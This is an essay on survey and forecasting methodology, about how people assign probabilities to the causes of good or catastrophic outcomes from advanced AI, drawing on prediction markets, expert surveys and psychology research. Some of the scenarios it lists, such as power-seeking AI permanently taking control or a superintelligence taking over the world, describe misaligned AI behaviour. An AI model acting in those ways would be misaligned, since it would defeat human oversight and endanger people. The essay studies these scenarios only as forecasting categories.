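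Asking for the "main reason" sounds more natural than asking for a ranking. In the two-thirds of good outcomes where only one safeguard worked, that safeguard is the main reason. In the remaining third, each respondent has to decide what "main" means, and the last section showed that it has many defensible meanings. The asker can leave the decision to a panel of judges, but must then specify whether respondents are forecasting the majority's choice or the share of judges who will name each safeguard. Suppose a forecaster expects 60% of judges to name alignment whenever both safeguards worked. If the majority decides, alignment gets 75%. If respondents forecast the share of judges, alignment gets 41.6% plus 60% of 33.1%, or about 61%.

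The Forecasting Research Institute ran into this difference with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It asked members what share of the panel would choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best match for the state of AI at the end of 2030. The average expert's answer for "rapid" was 23%. According to one critic in a discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, the institute first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then reworded its report after critics objected. An expert who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" would also answer 23%, but would see no chance of "rapid" being the panel's majority choice.

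Another remedy is to list the combinations: "alignment only", "oversight only" and "both". The forecaster answers 42%, 25% and 33%, and the asker can calculate the result of any tie rule afterwards. This loses no information, but the list soon becomes too long as factors are added. Three factors can combine in seven ways if at least one holds, five factors in 31 ways, and 15 factors in 32,767. In the discussion of *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, one commenter described a project that breaks scenarios into dimensions, such as the speed of progress or the type of AI, with three or four conditions for each. Without some ranking by likelihood, there were tens of millions of possible combinations.

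One extra option is enough for most purposes, worded as "two or more of these worked, and any one of them would have been sufficient". In the example, it would receive the 33%, and the other two options would then have a clear meaning. With more than two factors, it would show how much of the answer depends on the tie rule, but not which factors overlapped.

The asker can also split the futures by one observable question at a time. Did governments or companies delay the most powerful systems by at least a year? Did overseers catch and shut down a system that was trying to do serious harm? Each question divides every remaining group in two, so the groups can't overlap. If we treat these two events as signs of slower development and working oversight, the forecaster's good outcomes divide like this:

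| | Oversight worked | Oversight failed |
|---|---|---|
| Development slowed | 39% | 18% |
| Development did not slow | 19% | 23% |

(The figures sum to 99% because of rounding.) Asking about oversight first would give the same four groups. A priority order uses similar questions but stops at the first "yes", so its results depend on the order. The weakness of this remedy is that the groups record what happened but not why the outcome was good. It also favours factors that leave public evidence. The dates of a delay or the log of a shutdown can be checked, but a successfully aligned system may look the same as one that was never dangerous.

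### Yudkowsky's market

The best-known list of explanations for a good outcome from advanced AI shows most of these difficulties. In *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects disaster by default, asks traders on Manifold to bet play money on the reason things went well. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. The market has 15 options lettered A to O, a catch-all, and a joke option that mocks arguments built by listing many ways to succeed.

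"Okay" is a demanding standard here. The outcome must achieve at least 20% of the value that the best possible future with superhuman AI could have achieved, and people alive today must escape death and other awful fates. A world in which humanity survives comfortably but gets only a small part of the reachable universe would not qualify. One trader remarked that reaching 20% looks harder than alignment, which would make alignment only part of the explanation, yet most of the options concern alignment or the time available for it. Option L, in which civilization collapses before AGI and a wiser one takes its place, changes the standard by counting the outcome as okay even if many people alive now die. Another trader objected that the delay alone would put too much of the universe out of reach for the outcome to achieve 20%.

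Prices changed considerably across six copies of the page. The number of traders rose from 553 to 593 over this period. The months are approximate.

| Option, in brief | June 2025 | July 2025 | Sept. 2025 | Nov. 2025 | Dec. 2025 | Feb. 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J. Simple training makes AI kind | 23% | 17% | 16% | 17% | 18% | 19% |
| C. Ordinary alignment work proves easier than Yudkowsky predicts | 8% | 15% | 7% | 13% | 7% | 9% |
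| M. AI does the alignment research | 9% | 13% | 12% | 7% | 6% | 9% |
| I. Progress is gradual enough to learn from mistakes | 5% | 8% | 9% | 7% | 5% | 18% |
| K. A new, easier-to-align kind of AI wins | 12% | 9% | 14% | 7% | 5% | 6% |
| E. AI's strange goals happen to suit people | 1% | 3% | 1.9% | 1.5% | 33% | 1.3% |
| Catch-all | 8% | 8% | 12% | 9% | 8% | 16% |
| *J, C and M together* | 40% | 45% | 35% | 37% | 31% | 37% |

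J, C and M could easily all be true. Suppose a leading company uses its AI systems to design better training, the training turns out to be simple, and the company finishes the work before its rivals catch up. A historian could then choose any of the three. Together they held 45% of the market's probability in July 2025 and 37% in the latest copy. Option I also fits if progress was gradual, which brings the latest total to 55%. Since all four could describe one future, the split among them may reflect traders' guesses about which option will be chosen as much as their views about AI.

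Option O, in which early AI makes civilization saner and better at coordinating, has a note that it does not in principle exclude every other answer. Putting the note only on O suggests that the other options exclude each other. But B, in which humanity delays AI and makes a tremendous effort until it solves alignment, might well come about because of O. B also combines two factors from the running example, slower development and alignment, whereas some options name only one.

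A trader on Yudkowsky's market asked why the options were exclusive, since survival would probably involve a mixture. Another replied with the rule from the older market that inspired this one. Under that rule, the market's creator picks the option closest to the explanation of why people survived, but may divide the result among several that contributed significantly. These two methods give different prices. In the running example, an equal division would make alignment worth 58%, while a single winner could make it worth anything from 42% to 75%. In July 2025, after a trader complained that option E was underspecified, Yudkowsky added a partial priority order for it, under which a different option wins if careful alignment work produced the okay outcome.

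Because the prices must sum to 100%, changes in them are also hard to interpret. Between November and December 2025, E rose from 1.5% to 33%, which cut the total for all other options from 98.5% to 67%. If the other options had all shrunk in proportion, each would have kept 68% of its price. B would have fallen from 9% to 6%, and I, K and O from 7% to 5%, which matches their actual December prices. Someone following only B would have seen it lose a third of its value, though E's rise alone accounts for the loss. By the following February, E was back at 1.3%.

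A few traders can easily move prices in a play-money market with little activity, so none of these prices deserves much weight as a forecast. Someone created a duplicate of the market so that traders could bet against options. Its 13 traders put K first at 20% and J at only 4%, whereas J led in five of the six copies of the main market. Being able to bet against a popular option might have lowered J's price, but 13 traders are too few to tell that from chance. The main market's discussion page now shows bets against options too.

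The tag market, by contrast, tries to remove the overlap by not requiring prices to sum to 100%. The AI researcher Rob Bensinger found Yudkowsky's options long, dense and partly overlapping, which made relative probabilities hard to assign, so he sorted them by tags such as "huge alignment effort" and "new AI paradigm". Traders can bet that any number of tags will be true, and someone who expects both a slowdown and a huge alignment effort no longer has to choose between them. Because the prices sum to 410%, they can't be read as shares of a whole.

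### The 2020 survey of researchers

The same problem arose in an earlier survey, which Clarke, Carlier and Schuett report in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021). In August 2020, they sent an online questionnaire to 135 people working on AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably permanent loss, and gave probabilities for five scenarios and "other".

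- *Superintelligence*: a single hostile system quickly becomes able to take over the world.
- *Influence-seeking*: training accidentally produces many systems that seek power, and people permanently lose control.
- *Easy-to-measure goals*: AI systems pursue what people can measure instead of what they care about, and people lose some of their influence over the future.
- *War*: developments in AI lead to, or worsen, a war that causes the catastrophe.
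- *Misuse*: someone uses AI deliberately to cause it.

The median probability for each named scenario was between 10% and 12.5%, and for "other" it was 20%. (Medians, unlike averages, need not sum to 100% even when every respondent's answers do.) But individual respondents did not consider the scenarios equally likely. Nearly all (96%) gave at least one scenario 10% or less, and 64% did so for at least three. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave it 70% or more. For superintelligence, a quarter of answers were at or below 5% and a quarter were at or above 20%.

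Clarke and colleagues give a benchmark for this spread. If respondents had split evenly into six camps, each certain of a different option, the average distance from the mean would have been about 28 percentage points. The actual distances were between 9 and 18 points, so respondents disagreed substantially but were not close to total polarization. They also had little confidence in their answers. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (the certainty people have about a fair die).

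It is unclear how much of the disagreement was about AI and how much was about where to put overlapping cases. Clarke and colleagues wrote partial priority orders into the definitions. "Easy-to-measure goals" excluded cases where superintelligence or influence-seeking also occurred, and "misuse" excluded misuse in a war that would not have happened without AI. But the definitions gave no order between war and the first three scenarios. If two countries fought over AI, and influence-seeking systems took control during the fighting, a respondent could reasonably have chosen either scenario. In the comments on *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, one of its authors acknowledged limitations "especially with regards to the mutual exclusivity of different scenarios" and advised readers to treat the results only as signposts.

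The definitions also used different causal tests. "War" had to pass a but-for test (the catastrophe would not have occurred without the developments in AI), and its immediate cause had to be deliberate human action. The definition of the outcome also used a but-for test, since it covered any catastrophe that people could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. A commenter pointed out that this would include a nuclear war in 2050 that happened because nobody had yet built an AI able to prevent it. Clarke and colleagues had intended to include such cases but had not told respondents, and one respondent remembered being unsure how to treat them.

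A change in a scenario's share is as ambiguous here as a change in a market price. In the survey, 69% of respondents said they had lowered their probability for the superintelligence scenario since entering the field. Clarke and colleagues warn that these respondents may only have come to think that some other catastrophe would happen first, without finding the superintelligence scenario any less plausible.

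Correlations between answers are also hard to interpret when the answers have to sum to 100%. If six such answers vary equally, their correlations will average −0.2, whatever respondents think about the links between scenarios. So the weak correlations that Clarke and colleagues reported between some pairs of scenarios may not mean that belief in one is largely unrelated to belief in the other. They also told people to skip any scenario they had considered for less than an hour. This probably kept out some careless guesses, but when someone skips a scenario, their answers no longer divide up all of the probability, and the blank doesn't mean 0%.

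A reader later tried to derive priorities from the shares, calculating that work on cooperation was about half as important as work on difficult alignment problems. Clarke objected that the scenarios overlapped and did not match fields of work, since better cooperation would probably make both war and misaligned AI less likely. Similarly, in the running example, a list that names only the two safeguards gives slower development no share, even though slower development helps both.

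The survey covered bad outcomes, and we can't invert its results to learn about good ones. In the running example, only a third of good outcomes are ties. But a bad outcome requires both safeguards to fail, so if forecasters had to choose from a list of failures the one that explained the catastrophe, every bad outcome would be a tie. Depending on the tie rule, alignment's failure could get any share from 0% to 100%. Clarke and colleagues largely avoided this problem by listing kinds of catastrophe instead of failed safeguards.

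Evidence of this sort is still scarce. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, noted that researchers still lacked data on which scenarios experts find most plausible. LEAP has since asked about related topics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) covers the factors that panelists think will enable or block AGI by 2040. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a wave that ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, and asked about particular harms, often assuming slower or faster progress. Neither set of questions covers what would explain a good outcome, so the answers don't update the 2020 shares.

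### Designing the catch-all

Respondents use a catch-all option for different purposes. Some have a definite scenario in mind that the list omits, while others expect a mixture of the named scenarios or have no idea what will happen. Readers can't tell which from the number alone. In the 2020 survey, "other" had the highest median of any option, at 20%, and some respondents described what they meant in free-form comments. Most of the scenarios they described had no public write-up, so the comments were more informative than the median. A questionnaire with a catch-all should always leave space for comments.

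Yudkowsky's catch-all covers something wonderful that no listed option describes well, which might include a future in which J, B and O each played a part. Its price rose from 8% to 16% between December 2025 and February 2026. Traders may have come to expect something nobody had listed, or they may have given up on choosing between overlapping options. An asker can separate these two cases by adding an option for combinations and wording the catch-all as "something that none of these options covers, even in part".

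People who never thought AI was dangerous also need an option. One trader asked which choices would appeal to machine-learning researchers who don't worry about AI risk, and suggested C or J if they think alignment is easy, or perhaps E if they think it isn't a problem. Another added G, in which nothing much more capable than modern humanity can be built or can manage without human cooperation. The opinion that there was little danger to begin with could therefore be spread across four options. If it has no option of its own, some people who hold it will choose the catch-all, and the rest will choose answers that make particular safeguards look more important than they believe.

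The meaning of a catch-all depends on the other options in the list. If the asker in the running example listed only alignment and counted ties under it, the catch-all would hold 25%, all of it oversight. Adding oversight to the list would then reduce the catch-all to zero. Yudkowsky warns on his page that the catch-all's meaning may change when someone adds an option, so its prices before and after aren't comparable. A new option should take its share only from the catch-all, but people tend to give a possibility more probability once someone has split it into named parts, which Yudkowsky also warns about. An asker who wants to follow answers over time should therefore keep giving the old list to some respondents and try the new one on others.

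When respondents write the options themselves, serious suggestions can rank below less serious ones. A second version of Yudkowsky's market lets traders add their own answers, and in mid-2025, with 349 traders, the leading ones were "We create a truth economy" at 15% and "Eliezer finally listens to Krantz" at 14%. Krantz is a trader on the site who had also bet heavily on option K in the main market, and who has said that the main purpose of such bets is to convey information to people with influence over research. Third, at 12%, was a long complaint about Yudkowsky's reasoning. More serious suggestions, such as worldwide coordination against unsafe AI, ranked lower, at 6%. Write-in answers are still useful as raw material, since an asker can collect them from one group, merge equivalent ones, remove the jokes, and give the edited list to a different group.

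## How splitting and naming factors changes the answers

The options listed in a question affect the probabilities people give, even when a catch-all option covers everything left out. Psychologists have studied this since the 1970s, when they asked people why cars fail to start.

### Missing branches

A *fault tree* is a diagram that sorts the ways a system can fail into branches. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a tree for a car that won't start and asked how many of every 100 such failures belonged to each branch. One group of 93 people saw all seven branches, while two other groups, of 29 and 26, each saw a tree with three branches missing.

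| Branch | Full tree | First short tree | Second short tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26 | 43 | – |
| Starting system | 20 | – | 36 |
| Fuel system | 19 | 31 | – |
| Ignition system | 14 | – | 34 |
| Other engine problems | 8 | 12 | – |
| Mischief or vandalism | 5 | – | 7 |
| All other problems | 8 | 14 | 23 |
| *What "all other problems" should have been* | 8 | 47 | 61 |

People assigned only a small part of the missing branches' failures to "all other problems" and the rest to the branches still listed. If they had noticed what was missing, they would have put all of those failures under "all other problems". The battery's share rose from 26 to 43 without any new information about batteries.

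Car mechanics with an average of 15 years' experience made the same mistake to a lesser degree, giving the catch-all 22% when they should have given it 44%. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later experiment with fault trees, likewise found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still did not adjust fully. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that a set of faults got a larger share when the tree showed it as two branches instead of one. Adding detail to the tree without adding branches made little difference.

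Edward Hirt and John Castellan offered a less damning explanation in 1988. People who find no branch for the battery may count a flat battery under "starting system", which is a reasonable reading of a vague label. This probably matters more for AI than for cars, because the labels overlap more. If a list of explanations for a good outcome leaves out slower development, some respondents will count it under "alignment methods worked", since the extra time helped the methods work. Both explanations imply that estimates for catch-all categories are too low, perhaps including the 20% median for "other" in the 2020 survey by Clarke and colleagues.

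### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Each description A has a *support*, s(A), which is the strength of the evidence a person sees for it. If exactly one of A and B is true, the person's probability for A is

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)].

The theory also assumes that a description gains support, or at least loses none, when it names its parts, and that the parts have at least as much support when people judge them one by one. For homicide, this means

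s(homicide) ≤ s(homicide by an acquaintance or a stranger) ≤ s(homicide by an acquaintance) + s(homicide by a stranger).

Naming the parts of a possibility should therefore raise the probability people give it (the *unpacking effect*), and naming the parts of its rivals should lower it. Suppose exactly one of four explanations is true, all four have equal support, and a person judges each one against "something else". If the person gives the three unnamed rivals full weight, each explanation gets 25%. If the person gives them half weight, each explanation gets 1 / (1 + 0.5 × 3), or 40%, and the four answers sum to 160%.

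Doctors gave similar answers. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a heart-attack patient to 52 physicians and asked each how likely one of four prognoses was, from dying in hospital to living more than ten years. The average answers were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, a total of 164%. They also asked half of a group of 149 medical students how likely the patient was to survive the hospital stay, and the other half how likely the patient was to die during it. The averages were 78% and 21%, close to the total of 100% that the theory predicts when there are only two possibilities. So people give too little weight to the possibilities a question leaves unnamed, rather than simply exaggerating the one it asks about.

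On an exclusive list, where shares must add up to 100%, naming some of the possibilities covered by the catch-all raises the share given to that whole group and lowers the rest. Redelmeier and colleagues gave 59 hospital doctors a case of abdominal pain. Half divided 100% among two named diagnoses and "none of the above", and the other half had three more diagnoses on their list. "None of the above" got 50% on the short list, while the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" together got 69% on the long one. Gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, fell from 31% to 16%. An asker could probably make alignment methods look much less important by naming a few more explanations beside them.

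Naming possibilities can also change what people decide to do. In another test, 148 medical students read about a patient with a fever and a headache. When the text mentioned only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20% recommended a brain scan. When it also mentioned four more serious conditions, 32% did.

Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, examined what each person's probabilities added up to. They told 115 students and staff at Stanford University which course an imaginary student had taken, then asked how likely the student was to be majoring in each of four social sciences, exactly one of which had to be correct. Only seven people's answers summed to 100% or less. The totals were higher for courses typical of social science students, such as statistics, than for unusual ones such as modern physics. A typical course fits all four majors,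 so it made each seem likelier, even though all four could not become likelier at once. Similarly, a year of good news about AI might raise a forecaster's separate probability for every explanation of a good outcome, even if the explanations were mutually exclusive.

Unpacking can lower a probability as well as raise it. *Unpacking Unpacking* (Redden and Frederick, 2011) reports six studies in which it often made an event seem less likely, especially when people already had the details in mind. Redden and Frederick argue that a long description is harder to take in and that people treat the difficulty as a sign that the event is improbable. Steven Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that naming unusual examples can also lower a probability. People thought death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" less likely than death from "disease". AI researchers who already know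 the usual stories about the future may therefore respond to a detailed list differently from the public, so an asker can't assume that extra detail will raise both groups' answers.

### The pull towards equal shares

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, showed that the number of options listed affects the probabilities people assign, even when nobody has forgotten a possibility. They suggest that people start by giving every listed option an equal share, then adjust too little for what they know. This *partition dependence* was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it. They argue that forgotten possibilities and vague categories cannot fully explain the effect.

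The wording of a question can have the same effect without any list. In 2003, Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich asked some people how likely it was that Sunday would be hotter than any other day of the coming week, and others how likely it was that the hottest day would be Sunday. Both questions describe the same event, but the first suggests two possibilities, so people start near 1/2, and the second suggests seven, so they start near 1/7. An asker could easily shift forecasters' answers by accident when choosing between "Will alignment matter more than every other factor?" and "Will the factor that matters most be alignment?"

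The finding has held up fairly well. In *Revisiting Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated four of the 2003 studies with 603 Americans, which gave them a better than 95% chance of detecting the original effects, according to the review platform Peer Community In. They consider the replication mostly successful but found the bias "more nuanced and context-dependent than expected". The effects were weaker than in 2003, and the list of supported results omits the fourth study. A public database of replications, FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, records the outcome as "mixed". An asker should therefore expect some pull towards equal shares but shouldn't estimate its size from an experiment about the weather.

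### Many ways to succeed, many steps to success

On the page for *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, Yudkowsky warns that dividing the good outcome into many stories makes it look more likely, because each story gives people another chance to overestimate something. He also warns that dividing it into many steps that must all happen makes it look less likely. He calls the second error the *multiple-stage fallacy* and the first its "disjunctive dual", meaning the same mistake made with "or" instead of "and".

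The running example shows how large the first error can be. The forecaster believes a good outcome has a probability of 61.6%. Suppose each answer is a weighted average, with 70% weight on the forecaster's belief and 30% on an equal share for every option. If the forecaster believes an option has probability *p*, their answer for it on a list of *n* options is then 0.7*p* + 0.3/*n*.

| Options for a good outcome | Options for a bad outcome | Stated chance of a good outcome |
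|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 58% |
| 3 | 1 | 66% |
| 1 | 3 | 51% |
| 15 | 1 | 71% |

The answer ranges from 51% to 71% even when the forecaster's beliefs stay the same. Yudkowsky's list can't inflate the total this way, because it takes the okay outcome as given. The danger is that readers will see 15 ways to succeed and conclude that success is likely.

A well-known case of the second error is the forecaster Nate Silver's August 2015 estimate of Donald Trump's chances of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump would have to get through, gave each roughly even odds, and multiplied these to get about 2%. Trump won the nomination. One result doesn't prove a 2% forecast wrong, but Yudkowsky used this one to describe three habits that make such products too small. People fail to raise the later probabilities after assuming the earlier stages went well, they avoid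 probabilities close to 100%, and they leave out routes to the outcome that skip some of the stages.

All three habits can distort an estimate of whether alignment methods will work. Suppose that success requires five steps, and that the forecaster gives each one a 70% chance on its own. Multiplying gives 0.7⁵, or 17%. But suppose every step depends on whether the leading developers are competent, which the forecaster thinks is 60% likely. If they are, each step has a 95% chance of success, and if they aren't, 32.5%, which averages out to 70%. The chance that all five succeed is then 0.6 × 0.95⁵ + 0.4 × 0.325⁵, or 47%, because each success is evidence of competence and so makes the next more likely. The correct answers for the five steps in order, each assuming that the earlier ones succeeded, are 70%, 83%, 90%, 93% and 94%.

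A forecaster who understands this but never answers above 85% would get 36%. If the asker then treated those five steps as the only way to a good outcome and forgot oversight, they would report a 36% chance of a good outcome, while the forecaster in the running example puts it at 62%.

### Does conditioning remove the danger?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that leaving a question undivided has its own risk, because a single judgment can hide how many things have to be true. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he divided the case for a catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 into six claims and gave them probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, each assuming that the earlier claims were true. The product is about 5%. Someone who puts the whole at 40% without listing any steps is committed to an average of about 86% for each claim, and might not accept that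 after seeing the six written down.

Small errors in the steps compound into a large error in the product. Raising each of Carlsmith's first five numbers by ten percentage points increases the product from 5% to 12%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

In 2026, users of the forum LessWrong argued about whether careful conditioning solves the problem. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog had listed five ways humanity might avoid catastrophe and estimated the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones had failed. The estimates were 10% that nobody would ever build superintelligence, 70% that ordinary training would align it, 70% that further research would, 60% that an alarming incident would lead people to shut the technology down, and 20% that the AI would be unable to defeat humanity. The chance that all five fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 2.6%.

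A critic replied that saying "I'm conditioning on the earlier stages" doesn't mean that one has done it. The third stage assumes that ordinary training has already failed to align the AI, yet some of the reasons for optimism at that stage again relied on training. The critic also objected to giving a late stage a number merely because it sounds reasonable. Someone who assumes that humanity has to survive superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, and gives each year a 99% chance of survival, ends up with a 63% chance of catastrophe. Dividing the question this way makes the good outcome look too unlikely, whereas the critic thought the blogger's five stages made it look too likely.

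One commenter defended the blogger's approach by arguing that if a catastrophe requires several things to go wrong, avoiding it requires only one of them to go right. That is true, but the probability of catastrophe still depends on how likely the later safeguards are to fail once the earlier ones have. If the failure of ordinary training were a sign that the problem was harder in general, the last three chances of failure might be 60%, 70% and 90% instead of 30%, 40% and 80%, and the answer would be 10% instead of 2.6%. Multiplying conditional probabilities gives the right answer if the probabilities are right, so conditioning properly removes the first of the three habits. It doesn't correct for the reluctance to give extreme numbers or for missing routes. For instance, the five stages left out misuse of an AI that does what its users want, which the blogger had estimated separately at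 8%.

### A narrower cause with a higher probability

AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers include an experiment on how naming a cause affects the answers. Grace and colleagues asked randomly chosen groups different versions of a question about how likely something was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and no respondent saw more than one version.

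| Cause named in the question | Year | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances" | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% |
| "Future AI advances" | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| "Future AI advances", within the next 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

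A loss of control over advanced AI can happen only if AI advances, so loss of control should be no more likely a cause than AI advances. Yet its median estimate was twice as high in both years. Without newer results, nobody knows whether this pattern has lasted.

The doubled median exaggerates the effect. Many people answer in round numbers, and in 2023 only 51% of those asked about loss of control gave 10% or more, so a slightly different sample could have lowered the median. The 2023 means differ by 3.2 percentage points, about 2.7 times the standard error, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The 2022 groups differed in the same direction but were too small to be conclusive on their own.

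According to support theory, the gap would arise because the narrower question names a vivid mechanism. Respondents may also have read the questions differently. Someone might take "AI advances causing human extinction" to mean that the technology does the damage directly, and not think of people losing control of it. Either way, someone who asks about a named mechanism can get a higher probability for it than for the broader category that contains it. The version limited to 100 years narrows the event without naming a mechanism, and its mean was slightly lower, as it should be.

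Another question in the 2023 survey fits the pull towards equal shares. Grace and colleagues asked 2,704 people to suppose that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then to divide 100% among five kinds of long-run impact, from extremely good to extremely bad. The mean for "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 9.0%. It should have been at least as high as in the other versions, because the category is, if anything, broader than extinction or disempowerment, and respondents were told to assume that very capable AI arrives. Instead it was lower, and an equal share is also lower with five options (20%) than with yes and no (50%). The medians are weaker evidence, since this question's median was also 5%.

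The survey also has a result that resembles the multiple-stage fallacy. Respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047. A different group was asked the same about every *occupation*, after first considering truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers and naming a job likely to be among the last to be automated. Their combined forecast reached 50% only in 2116. Grace and colleagues don't know why the gap is so large. They suggest that working through examples may have changed people's expectations, but only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so we can't attribute all of the gap to the examples.

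### Reducing the effect

Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities described in similar detail. For a questionnaire about AI, this means writing as many branches for bad outcomes as for good ones. The evidence for this remedy is indirect, because their experiments show the harm done by uneven detail but don't test whether even detail makes answers more accurate. The fault-tree results suggest that the number of branches matters more than the number of words in each. Balancing the list keeps the asker from tilting the result towards either side, but it still pulls answers towards 50%. In the running example, three branches on each side would give 58%, the same as a plain question about good or bad.

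Giving different lists to random groups does more, because it shows how strongly the list pulls answers toward equal shares. In the example, a group that sees three good branches and one bad answers 65.6%, and a group that sees one good and three bad answers 50.6%. The equal share of the good branches differs by 50 points between the lists (75% against 25%), so a 15-point gap in the answers means that the equal share has a weight of 0.3. The average answer, 58.1%, is then 0.7 times the underlying belief plus 15 points, so the underlying belief is 61.6%. Real groups won't follow the formula so neatly, and the method needs large samples because a random difference between groups could look like a bias. But a wide gap would be a reason not to trust either group's answer to the nearest ten points.

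*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* uses a similar model to reduce partition dependence. If every yes/no answer is pulled equally towards 50%, subtracting one answer from another removes the constant amount this adds. The forecaster in the example would say 47.2% for "alignment works" and 58.1% for "alignment or oversight works". The difference is 10.9 points, which is 0.7 times the true chance that oversight alone works, 15.6%. The asker still needs to estimate the 0.7. One way to do this is to ask separately about each option in a complete set of mutually exclusive options and see how far the answers add up to more than 100%.

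Another option is to ask about frequencies, as in "out of 100 futures like this one, how many would go well?" Tversky and Koehler report that the sum of the estimates for the parts exceeds the estimate for the whole by less when people judge frequencies than when they judge probabilities. The benefit may be smaller for advanced AI, because nobody has seen it arrive 100 times, whereas mechanics can picture 100 cars that won't start.

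The easiest remedy is to ask for the total probability of a good outcome before showing any explanations of it, and only then present the exclusive list. The number of explanations on the list then can't raise the first answer. Two groups of medical students gave encouragingly consistent answers about opposite outcomes, 78% for survival and 21% for death, but consistent answers can still be wrong. Students who believed that the patient had a 90% chance of surviving, and who leaned towards 50% as strongly as the forecaster in the example, would have said 78% for survival and 22% for death. Missing and divided branches can also still affect the second answer in all the same ways, so an asker who cares about the shares as well as the total should still vary the list between groups.

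## Asking a separate yes/no question about each factor

Question writers can ask about each factor separately if they don't want the probabilities to have to add up to 100%. Forecasters can then say that a slowdown and good oversight are both likely, and if the question writer adds a tenth factor, they have no logical reason to revise their other nine answers.

Three versions of the question sound alike:

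- *Plain forecast*: will alignment methods work?
- *Conditional forecast*: if the outcome is good, will alignment methods have worked?
- *Causal question*: if the outcome is good, will it be because alignment methods worked?

The forecaster in the running example gives a different answer to each question. The last row uses "because" in the but-for sense, one of several the asker could choose.

| Version | Alignment | Oversight | Slower development | Total |
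|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain forecast | 46% | 36% | 40% | 122% |
| Conditional forecast | 75% | 58% | 57% | 190% |
| Causal question | 42% | 25% | 29% | 95% |

(The last row seems to sum to 96% only because of rounding.)

For alignment, the plain forecast and the causal answer happen to be only four points apart, so a reader who sees "alignment: 45%" in a results table can't tell which question people thought they were answering.

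The plain forecast is the easiest to answer and to check later, but it has no connection to the outcome. It becomes more useful beside the conditional forecast. Given both, and the overall chance of a good outcome, Bayes' rule yields the comparison that a policymaker needs:

P(good | factor) = P(factor | good) × P(good) / P(factor).

If development slows, the chance of a good outcome is 0.571 × 0.616 / 0.4, or 88%. Without a slowdown, it is 0.429 × 0.616 / 0.6, or 44%. The forecaster never had to imagine how a slowdown would change the outcome. The formula also reveals some contradictions. If the forecaster had said 85% instead of 75% for alignment in the conditional forecast, the chance of a good outcome given working alignment would come out at 114%, which is impossible.

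### Totals above 100%

The conditional forecasts add up to 190% because their total is the average number of listed factors that hold in a good future, not a probability. In the example, exactly one factor holds in 37% of good futures, two hold in 36%, and all three hold in 27%. The average is 0.37 + 2 × 0.36 + 3 × 0.27, or 1.9.

Dividing every answer by the total, 1.9, makes the column sum to 100% and gives alignment 39%, oversight 31% and slower development 30%. Alignment's 39% doesn't match the chance that it worked (75%), its but-for share (42%) or its Shapley share (49%). It also depends on which other factors are in the questionnaire. Adding a fourth item, about a signing ceremony that accompanies every slowdown but has no effect, would lower alignment's rescaled figure to 30% even though the forecaster's answer about alignment was still 75%.

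Rescaling also hides disagreements. Suppose a second forecaster gives each factor half as much: 37%, 29% and 29%. After rescaling, the two forecasters' answers look identical. But the first expects about two of the factors to hold in a typical good future, and the second expects fewer than one. The second forecaster's answers total 95%, so in at least 5% of good futures none of the three factors held and something else must explain the outcome. An asker who gets a total well below 100% should find out what that other explanation is, but rescaling would hide the low total.

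A high total may reflect real overlap between the factors, or it may come from the habit, described in the last section, of giving each named possibility too much probability. Asking how likely it is that two factors both worked can help show which. Suppose someone says that in a good future alignment will have worked with probability 85%, oversight with probability 70%, and both with probability 33%. The probability that at least one worked would then be 85 + 70 − 33, or 122%, which is impossible, so at least one of the three answers is wrong.

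### What separate answers leave out

The combined effect of two safeguards depends on how often they work in the same futures, and separate answers contain no information about that. Take only the forecaster's plain forecasts, 0.46 for alignment and 0.36 for oversight. The chance that at least one works is

P(A or O) = P(A) + P(O) − P(A and O) = 0.82 − P(A and O).

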